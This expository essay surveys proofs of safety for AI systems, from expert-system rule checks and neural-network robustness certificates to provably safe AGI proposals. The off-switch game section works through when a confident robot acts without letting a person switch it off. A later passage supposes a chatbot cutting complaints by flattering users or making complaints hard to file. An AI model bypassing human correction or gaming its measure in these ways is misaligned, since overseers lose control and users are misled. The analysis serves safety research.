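The proof fails at the third rule, which shows that the store needs either stronger bags or a stricter rule. Each rule seems sensible, and the fault appears only when someone compares the definition of "full" with the weight of small items. Even after either repair, the proof would not show whether the program packs bags well.

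Few developers tried anything like this. Rushby quoted Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle in which nobody required checks on expert systems because nobody knew how to do them, and nobody knew how because nobody had done them. In July 1986 Phil Rossomando of GE Space Systems wrote to AIList Digest (1986), an online discussion list, that he had searched extensively for work on verifying such systems but found little and had to come up with his own ideas. That summer's main American AI conference included a panel by Friedland, McCune and Shortliffe (1986), *Are AI Systems Ready to Be Trusted in Critical Applications?*, whose full title added "Will They Ever Be?"

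### Consistent rules and competent advice

The checks could often show that an expert system's rules agreed with one another and covered every case, but not that the system was as good as an expert. For programs that diagnosed some kinds of machines, developers could test this by simulating faults. Rushby suggested putting a fault into a mathematical model of an electrical circuit, calculating the symptoms and giving them to the diagnostic program. Because the developers know which fault they put in, they can score thousands of answers automatically. The result measures the program's competence if the model is accurate.

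Medicine had few models that good, so developers had to compare their programs with people. But people are an uncertain standard, as Rushby showed with an experiment on predicting students' grades at the University of Oregon. The expert judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the real grades, where 1 would be perfect. Adding up the same kinds of information with equal weights gave 0.60. An expert system that copied those judges faithfully would have copied their mistakes too.

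According to a seminar notice in AIList Digest, the computer scientist Brian Smith went further, telling a conference panel that there were no techniques for studying the relationship between a model and the world. That claim is too strong for the satellite, since engineers can compare their model with the satellite itself. It better fits a set of medical rules drawn only from interviews with a specialist.

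Rules from a statute are a more promising case. In 2025 Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat described CUTECat, a tool for checking programs written in Catala, a language for turning laws into code. Laws often state a general rule and add exceptions in later articles, so two exceptions may apply to the same person and give different results, as R1 and R2 do. CUTECat analyzes the program's conditions to generate test cases that reach every branch. It produced hundreds of thousands of test cases for laws including the French housing benefit rules.

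In any of these cases, a lawyer can check the program's answer against the text of the law, which is separate from the program and determines what people are entitled to. Lawyers may disagree about what the text means, but they have one to consult, whereas the doctors who rated MYCIN's prescriptions had only their own judgement.

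## What can be proved about systems that see, move and learn

Engineers were proving things about moving machines long before anyone built an expert system, because they can often describe a machine's motion with equations and state in metres or degrees where it should end up. Developers could read every rule in an expert system and still not be able to prove that its advice was good. Someone who thinks of AI as the study of all intelligence would be mostly wrong to expect even less proof about how robots move, although robots may have no readable rules and work in surroundings that keep changing.

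### A quantity that keeps falling

The usual method comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published it in 1892. To prove that a machine will settle at a target, an engineer looks for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that depends on the machine's current state, such as its position and speed. In one simple version, V has to meet two conditions:

- V is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it.
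- Each step of the machine reduces V by at least a fixed percentage.

If both conditions hold, V shrinks towards zero, so the machine must approach the target. The engineer can show this without working out the machine's path.

Suppose a robot follows a line painted on a factory floor, and x is its distance from the line in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. Ten times a second, the controller steers to halve this distance, so the next distance is 0.5x. If we choose V = x², the next value of V is 0.25x², a quarter of what it was. A robot that starts 0.8 metres away has V = 0.64, then 0.16, then 0.04. The same calculation works for every starting distance, whereas any number of test runs would cover only some of them.

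The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as far as the controller tells it to. If the motors actually move it g times as far, the next distance is (1 − 0.5g)x. V still falls whenever g is between 0 and 4, so the design would work with motors half or twice as strong as expected. But if a units error makes g equal to 5, the robot swings from 1 metre right of the line to 1.5 metres left, then 2.25 metres right. The proof remains valid, but it doesn't apply to this robot because its assumption about the motors is false.

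Engineers can also allow for outside pushes if they know their maximum size. Suppose a bump in the floor can move the robot by up to 0.1 metres at each step. Whenever the robot is more than 0.2 metres from the line, halving the distance moves it back by more than the worst bump can push it away, so it settles to within about 0.2 metres of the line. The proof doesn't cover larger pushes, such as a forklift truck pushing the robot a metre sideways.

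### Harper's comparison of "classic" and "modern" AI

Proofs like this led Chris Harper, a doctoral student at the University of the West of England, to see robots as a promising subject for safety engineering. In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, Harper responded to an email debate from the autumn of 2000. Ken Frith had started the debate by asking how anyone could give assurance for a system that keeps changing itself as it learns.

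In what Harper called "classic" AI, intelligence is logical reasoning with symbols, as in expert systems. In his "modern" AI, intelligent behaviour comes from many simple connections between sensing and acting, as in Brooks's robots. He thought classic AI might be acceptable for advisory programs, such as those for medical diagnosis, because their rules can represent risk explicitly. He recommended modern AI for machines that move and could hurt someone, and considered proofs of stability its most promising mathematical basis.

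He had little evidence yet that this would work on a large scale. His own method had succeeded in simulations of a cart balancing a pole, and he was still finishing the physical version. He advised anyone who had to build a safety-critical system at the time to leave the AI out, to isolate it with conventional safety devices, or to turn down the job.

Harper used an accident to show how surroundings can make a reasonable design fail. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in bad weather and ran off the end of the runway. Its brakes and spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, came on late because its weight was not resting evenly on its wheels. Harper argued that the delay was correct, since braking on unevenly loaded wheels can send an aircraft off the side of the runway. He mainly blamed air traffic control for giving the pilots the wrong wind information, which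 led them to land too fast.

A proof about the braking logic would not have prevented this. If conditions outside the proof's assumptions occur once in a million flying hours, the proof can't show that accidents are rarer than that. Harper suggested that there might be little point in reducing the risk from a machine's internal failures to less than about a tenth of the risk from its surroundings.

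He also thought it was a mistake to demand the same kind of proof for a program's surroundings as for the program itself, because people can keep testing a theory of how aircraft behave on wet runways but can't prove it.

### Robustness certificates

Nobody has an equation for what a pedestrian looks like, the way engineers have equations for a robot's wheels. So researchers who want to prove something about a vision network usually ask only whether any small change to the pixels of one particular image could change the network's answer.

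Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to image x. A *robustness certificate* for an image x₀ and a distance ε is a proof of the following:

> For every image x in which each pixel value differs from that of x₀ by at most ε, f(x) = f(x₀).

This is a complete specification. P(x) requires x to be within ε of x₀, and Q requires x to get the same label as x₀. Anyone can write down both conditions because neither depends on a definition of "pedestrian".

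Testing can't replace the proof. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures to try.

The simplest method of proof passes whole ranges of numbers through the network instead of single images. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and commonly applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units:

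> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
>
> h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
>
> y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose the network answers "pedestrian" whenever y is above 0. The inputs are x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, which give y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. If each input may vary by 0.1, the ranges are as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. This is always positive, so h₁ has the same range.
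3. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and so does h₂.
4. y is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Since y is always above 0, the answer is "pedestrian" for every allowed input, and we have a robustness certificate.

The true range of y is narrower. Both units stay positive, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The intervals gave a lower limit of 0.6 by combining the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁. But these can't occur together, because h₂ is smallest when x₁ is 0.9 and h₁ is largest when x₁ is 1.1. The intervals therefore can't prove that y is above 0.7, although it is.

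A method is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can settle every question. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Many of the better methods keep track of where each number came from. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes one of these, the zonotope. We write x₁ as 1.0 + 0.1a and x₂ as 0.5 + 0.1b, where a and b can each be anything from −1 to 1. Then h₁ = 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.1b and h₂ = 1.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b. When we subtract h₁ from h₂, a cancels and leaves y = 1.0 + 0.2b, which gives the exact range, 0.8 to 1.2.

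This works perfectly here because neither unit switches between positive and zero. If both inputs were 1.0, x₁ − x₂ would range from −0.2 to 0.2, and h₁ would follow a different formula on each side of zero. A complete method can treat the two sides as separate cases and prove the property for each. With 300 units that might switch, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### The aircraft networks

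Researchers tried to avoid most of these cases in a study of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers were considering replacing a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units, took in five numbers describing the speeds, directions and distance of two aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

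*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that splits a unit into two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. The nested splits never came close to 300 deep. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never give the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, and that another network always gives the advice to turn strongly right when an aircraft is approaching nearby from the left.

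These networks had learned their behaviour and had no readable rules, much like Marr's Type 2 solutions. The engineers could still write Q, because a phrase like "approaching from the left" is easy to express as a range of angles. Writing Q would have been much harder if the networks had worked from camera images.

The method also found mistakes, though not always in the networks. In certain conditions, one network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn, but the researchers found an input for which it advised neither. They planned to retrain it. Another property stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This was false for 35 networks, but their behaviour was acceptable because they were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so Q needed changing instead of the networks.

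Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on four more. The proofs covered only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

### What the tools could prove by 2026

Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a limit of 116 seconds.

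The table shows the winner's results on seven of the 24 sets of problems. A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts.

| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | Advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steers a simulated drone | 275 | A Lyapunov function falls | 68 | 12 | 0 |
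| Draws a car at a given distance, then estimates the distance | 500,000 to 68 million | The estimate is close | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
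| Classifies large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Same label after chosen pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every problem about VGGNet-16, the largest network, but left unsolved more than a third of those about the small transformers, a type of network whose arithmetic is harder to bound than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on ε, the size of the changes allowed to the input. Katz and colleagues needed six seconds to prove an ACAS Xu network robust around one input for ε = 0.01, and four hours for ε = 0.1.

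α,β-CROWN's overall 94% depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Nearly a third concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and it settled all of these. Without them, its share falls to about 91%. It settled 38 of 60 problems in a set chosen to include difficult ones.

The drone problems combine Lyapunov's method with neural networks. One network controls the drone, and the tool checks that V falls over a range of states. Another small network, trained to approximate the equations for a drone flying in two dimensions, simulates the drone's motion. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone still has to show how closely a real drone follows it.

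Faster tools are also a partial answer to Frith's question about systems that learn. If engineers retrain the ACAS Xu networks, they can rerun all 186 checks in at most six hours, though that would be far too slow for a machine that adjusted its weights every second.

Verification tools can themselves be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built by having AI write the code, came second with none. On the transformer problems, another tool, ACT, reported proofs in all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. The designers of those problems had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers eventually want to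 require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Many tools treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and two computers may round differently. The organisers had to specify which software version would run the networks because an input very close to the boundary could count as a counterexample on one system but not on another.

The developers of the strongest current AI models don't publish the models' sizes, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a language model released with its weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained guaranteed bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but only for how its first two layers distribute attention among words.

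For a language model, P is also a problem, because there are too many possible inputs to check one at a time. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only feed inputs to a model and read the outputs would, in the worst case, have to try them all. It could do better if P described a structured set of inputs, such as all sentences that fit a certain pattern, but someone would still have to write a Q for the answers.

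### Why exact proofs can take so long

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can here by running the network on the counterexample. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a fast (polynomial-time) method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

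The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It asks whether we can choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause might be "a or b or not c". We can turn such a puzzle into a network by writing true as 1 and false as 0. That clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so we give the network a unit that computes:

> ReLU(c − a − b)

This is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The inputs might also take values such as 0.4, so for each variable x we add the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let y be the sum of all these terms. Then y is 0 if the inputs solve the puzzle, and above 0 otherwise. Proving that y is always above 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

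Restricting the network's shape doesn't make the problem much easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving such properties is already this hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Particular networks can still be easy to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

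Expert systems have the same difficulty. Suppose a system's rules mark a clause as true whenever one of its parts is true, and a final rule recommends drug D if all the clauses are true. To find out whether the system could ever recommend D, we have to find out whether any input makes every clause true. That problem is NP-complete, even though the rules are easy to read.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It held that the time needed for 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of cn, for some fixed c above zero. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives the new time limit, when the number of clauses is proportional to n, as:

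> 2 to the power of (a constant × n / √log n)

Dividing by √log n makes the exponent grow more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But √log n grows very slowly, only doubling as the number of variables goes from 65,536 to about 18 billion billion. The time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, and verifying networks exactly is still NP-complete. It remains unknown whether every NP problem has a fast method.

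The refutation removes support for some claims about how slow any exact method must be. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), for example, used the hypothesis to study questions about ReLU networks. Weaker assumptions may still support some of these claims. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't refute, still supports a weaker kind of lower bound.

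For now, Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm makes no practical difference to engineers who verify networks. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type would beat the existing ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

### What a certificate leaves out

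A robustness certificate shows that nearby images get the same label, but that label may be wrong for all of them. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" whatever the camera sees would get a certificate for every image and every ε, because its answer never changes.

Researchers partly deal with this by using test images that people have already labelled, and counting an image only if the network labels it correctly and also has a certificate for it. One network in the competition labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but only 66% were both correct and certified against changes of 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255. A similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were both correct and certified against changes of 8 steps. Both networks had special training to make them easier to certify, whereas ordinary networks label more than 95% of the same photographs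 correctly. The certified results also don't cover an image of a new street unless it is within a few brightness steps of a labelled photograph.

The changes that matter on a road are also much larger. One set of competition problems let the camera move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes thousands of pixels by far more than any of these certificates allows.

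A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In the competition's car-distance problems, the inputs are a distance and four numbers that vary the scene. A generator draws a car at that distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. P is now a range of distances and scenes, and Q requires the estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. Unlike the Q in a robustness certificate, this Q is about what is in the picture. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and it may draw cars badly or never draw one in fog. The result therefore depends on a model of the world, as it does with Lyapunov's method.

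Seshia and colleagues accepted that such models would always be incomplete. They proposed that designers identify which assumptions about the environment a proof needs and have the system check that those assumptions hold while it runs. They also suggested using software to infer specifications from examples of behaviour, though these specifications may include any mistakes in the examples.

Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop, and its controller brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian 28 metres away or less. If the reported distance is never wrong by more than 2 metres, the car will start braking for someone standing in the road at least 26 metres away. An engineer can prove this with arithmetic and a model of the brakes, however the detector works. The proof assumes the 2-metre limit on error, which engineers can test on real roads but can't derive from the pixels. A monitor could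 warn the driver about fog or a dirty lens, but to notice a pedestrian the camera had missed, it would need another sensor, such as radar, that had detected that person.

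## Proposals to build general AI with safety proofs

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. An engineer proving that a car will stop in time has to consider one kind of machine and one kind of accident, but an AGI could meet almost any situation and cause almost any kind of harm. Some researchers still hope to build one with a proof of safety. In arguing about this, they have had to explain what they mean by intelligence and what they would be proving.

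### Provably friendly AI

In the 2000s the best-known advocates of this idea worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own program many times, and any rewrite might damage its goals. If the risk were one in a million each time, the chance that the goals survived a million rewrites would be (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the system to prove, before each rewrite, that the new version would pursue the same goals. Such a proof would not show that the goals were good or that the program would achieve them.

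From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu, emailed AI researchers questions about risks from AI. Gyrodiot (2020) lists the interviews in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. In an early version of the questions, he asked whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly to us and our values" before trying to build AGI. One reader didn't know what "provably friendly" meant and doubted that researchers would. Kruel was interested in how researchers would interpret the phrase, but he later replaced the question with a plainer one about studying the risks.

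Several researchers rejected the idea of proving AI safe in *QA with experts on risks from AI 3*. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book about giving machines a conscience, compared it to demanding proof, based on someone's DNA, that they would never sin. He wanted developers to test AI with ordinary quality-assurance methods, and said it was a "pipe dream" to define friendliness to the human race, let alone prove it. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, said that people can prove only mathematical conclusions and that predictions about the world may always be wrong.

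Other answers depended on what the researcher meant by AI. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona said people could already build very specialised assistants and keep the ethical decisions for themselves. To go further, he said, they would first have to solve general intelligence, including vision, language and reasoning. William Uther said most researchers were building tools and weren't working on "artificial self-motivation". He thought friendliness was a worthwhile subject for a few people.

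Peter Bentley of University College London said in *QA with experts on risks from AI 2* that computers with any intelligence would be very friendly, because it would be stupid to get in the way of a species as dangerous as ours. If intelligence includes friendliness, an intelligent machine needs no separate proof that it is friendly. But somebody still has to show that the machine is intelligent in this sense, which is no easier than showing that it is friendly.

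Nils Nilsson thought work on the problem should start right away and grow as AGI came closer. In 1982 he had wanted to leave low-level vision and muscle control out of AI, but for Kruel's questions he used a much broader test, whether AI could do about 80% of human jobs, so a researcher's definition can change with the question. Kruel heard only from people who chose to answer, so the interviews don't show how common these opinions were.

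Wang developed his objection in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argued that an adaptive system develops new goals from its experience, so its designers can't guarantee its behaviour any more than parents can choose to have a child who will never become a criminal. He said that fixing the system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee safety, but then "the system won't be intelligent" and would be like an ordinary computer.

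In this exchange, a definition of AI leads to a conclusion about proof. Muehlhauser replied that his definition was broader and included Wang's systems. He defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve one's goals. He agreed that experience would change a system's intermediate goals, but he expected an advanced system to protect its final goals, because keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them. He didn't think anyone could yet build a friendly AI. He wrote that the idea "may be incoherent and impossible", but he wanted research on it because it might be the only way to secure a good future.

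Wang had two other objections that don't depend on his definition. He wondered where the specification would come from, since people rarely agree on anything. He also said a system with the right goals could still do damage out of ignorance in a new situation. Parnas had raised similar problems about missile-defence software, which nobody expected to develop its own goals.

Even the argument about changing goals doesn't rule out every useful proof. Suppose a bank uses an adaptive program that can make payments only through a separate, fixed program, which blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £1,000. An engineer can prove that the limit holds whatever the adaptive program learns and however its goals change. Wang's definition is a reason not to expect a proof about what the adaptive program will try to do, but the bank may care more about how much money it can pay out.

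Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him suggesting that such a proof might be possible only for a fictitious AGI that needed an impossible amount of computing power. He added that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories.

### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

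Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, wanted to change the definition of AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he rejected what he called the standard model, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Muehlhauser's definition follows this model. Russell worried that people would give a powerful machine the wrong objective and it would achieve it. He proposed building *beneficial* machines, whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives. Such a machine would start out uncertain about those objectives and learn about them from human behaviour.

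The standard model includes systems from both sides of the older dispute, such as a rule-based program that minimises a factory's costs and a robot that learns to walk by earning points.

Russell and his colleagues turned the idea into a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). A person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction. A related game, from *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), shows what one can prove. A robot has a plan worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (worth 0), or let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the plan if U is above 0 and switch the robot off if it is below 0. Letting the person decide is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U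 and 0, and the following always holds:

> average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The left side is the robot's expected payoff from letting the person decide, and the right side is its best expected payoff from deciding by itself. Suppose the robot estimates that the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

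The proof assumes that the person always chooses correctly. If the person makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than the 2 from acting at once when e is above 0.4. A more confident robot defers only to people who make fewer mistakes. If it assigns a 95% probability to the plan being good, acting at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will act without asking anyone who is wrong more than one time in 20. It may do this even when its confidence is misplaced.

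Russell's approach means that nobody has to write down everything people want. The output condition Q can require the machine to serve a person's preferences, whatever they are, as well as the evidence allows. But somebody still has to specify how preferences affect behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, warns that most kinds of data can't identify a person's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. For example, a woman who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts. Watching her for another ten years won't reveal which, but a robot has to know before deciding whether to buy her a gym membership or find her a ground-floor flat.

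### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general approach, called *guaranteed safe AI*. They argue that tests can't justify enough confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss serious failures. Evaluators had examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Under the proposal, a system would need a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three parts.

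| Part | What goes in | What comes out | A weak version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A situation and something the AI might do | What could happen next | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that assumes nothing, so that the proof holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events | Whether it is acceptable | The general impressions of a group of judges | A complete statement of what people want in every context |
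| Verifier | The AI or its proposed action, with the other two parts | A proof, or a limit on the probability of harm | A few improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam. The reservoir is 46 metres deep, and the specification is that the depth must never exceed 50 metres. According to the world model, rain and rivers add between 0 and 0.3 metres an hour, and open gates remove 0.4. The AI proposes to store water by keeping the gates shut for 10 hours and then opening them. In the worst case, the depth reaches 46 + 10 × 0.3 = 49 metres and then falls by 0.1 metres an hour, so the verifier can prove the plan is safe. If the AI proposes to keep the gates shut for 14 hours, the depth could reach 50.2 metres, and the verifier rejects the plan.

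Each part can fail separately. The world model in the example includes only rain, rivers and gates, so the proof would not cover a landslide. In October 1963, a mountainside slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy and sent a wave over the top that killed about 2,000 people. The specification limits only the depth, so it would accept a plan that released enough water to flood a campsite downstream.

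The verifier may take too long or contain errors, as some tools for checking neural networks did. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical as well as practical limits, and reports that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. This is a good reason not to expect one verifier to handle every system quickly. The designers of the dam's software can still require plans in a form that is easy to check.

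The sorting program needed no world model, because its Q only compares the output with the input. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about what happens after the AI acts, so they usually can't do without one. They also show how to allow for mistakes in the model. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least:

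> (1 − ε)ⁿ

A model that has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong each hour has only about a 42% chance of going a year without being wrong. If the hourly chance is one in ten million, that rises to 99.9%. But, as with the automatic landing system, nobody could establish such a low failure rate by observation alone.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list the things people might do, without predicting which they will do, and that the verifier could check the plan against all of them. This avoids false confidence, but very little may be provable. If any pedestrian might jump in front of a car at any moment, the verifier will reject almost every plan in which the car moves.

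Critics object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the guarantee will be strong enough to be useful. Proponents also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI could do harm by understanding a single vulnerability, while a safety proof has to account for all of them.

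The paper's examples show that a proof depends on whether the specification can be stated exactly. One is translating a program from C into Rust. Q requires the new program to behave the same way as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security holes, and these requirements can often be put in exact terms. Another is a medical adviser, which the paper specifies should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. That describes what people want from a doctor, but it isn't exact enough to serve as Q, as the disagreements among MYCIN's evaluators showed.

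Dalrymple and colleagues admit that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. A specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. If developers replaced harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, a capable system might reduce complaints by flattering people or making it difficult to complain.

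The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to try out the approach. The plan was for AI to help specialists write world models and proofs, and for a "gatekeeper" to check another AI's decisions in tasks such as running an electricity grid.

### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro had gone even further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), claiming that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They wrote that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and can require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Like Parnas in his dispute with McCarthy, they distinguished between a system that turns out to be safe and one that people have very good reason to believe is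 safe.

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success with a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool worked out the network's method and rewrote it as an ordinary program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training examples. This is a promising way to turn a network nobody can read into a program with a proof, but everyone already knew what correct addition means. Tegmark also proposed outlawing AGI without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling drugs without them.

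Andrew Dickson disagreed in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, which he posted online in 2024. He argued that strong proofs about how AI behaves in the physical world won't be possible, and that at best we may get guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

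Omohundro answered in the comments that physicists do have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, leaving out extremes such as black holes. One reader replied that scientists still can't work out from that theory how water freezes. They need measurements of real water, and they use different approximations for glass fibres, flowing liquids and computer chips. Both may be right, because a complete theory of particles doesn't give an engineer a usable model of a city if nobody can do the calculation.

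When another reader said that nobody could simulate a complex system far enough ahead, Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. His example was a weight on a spring. Without friction or outside pushes, its energy E stays constant:

> E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Here m is the weight's mass, v its speed, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. Since ½mv² is never negative, x can't exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight will stay within 10 centimetres of the resting point forever. The reader thought complex systems made of neural networks were highly unlikely to have such neat simplifications.

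Omohundro also gave the example of bridges. Mechanical engineers have detailed rules for building them, and many bridges have stood for hundreds of years. He wanted to write the rules in a proof assistant such as Lean and have AI designers prove that each new bridge follows them. That would catch many mistakes, but not mistakes in the rules themselves. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind four months after it opened. A proof that it met the design standards of the time would not have prevented this, because those standards didn't cover how wind could make such a light, flexible deck oscillate.

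Harm to other systems may be even harder to rule out. A third reader accepted that a programmer can prove a program never drives two motors in opposite directions at once. But suppose the program also sends ordinary requests to database servers on the internet, and a particular series of them triggers an unknown bug in one old server. To prove that the program never triggers such a bug, someone would have to describe how every other system might break.

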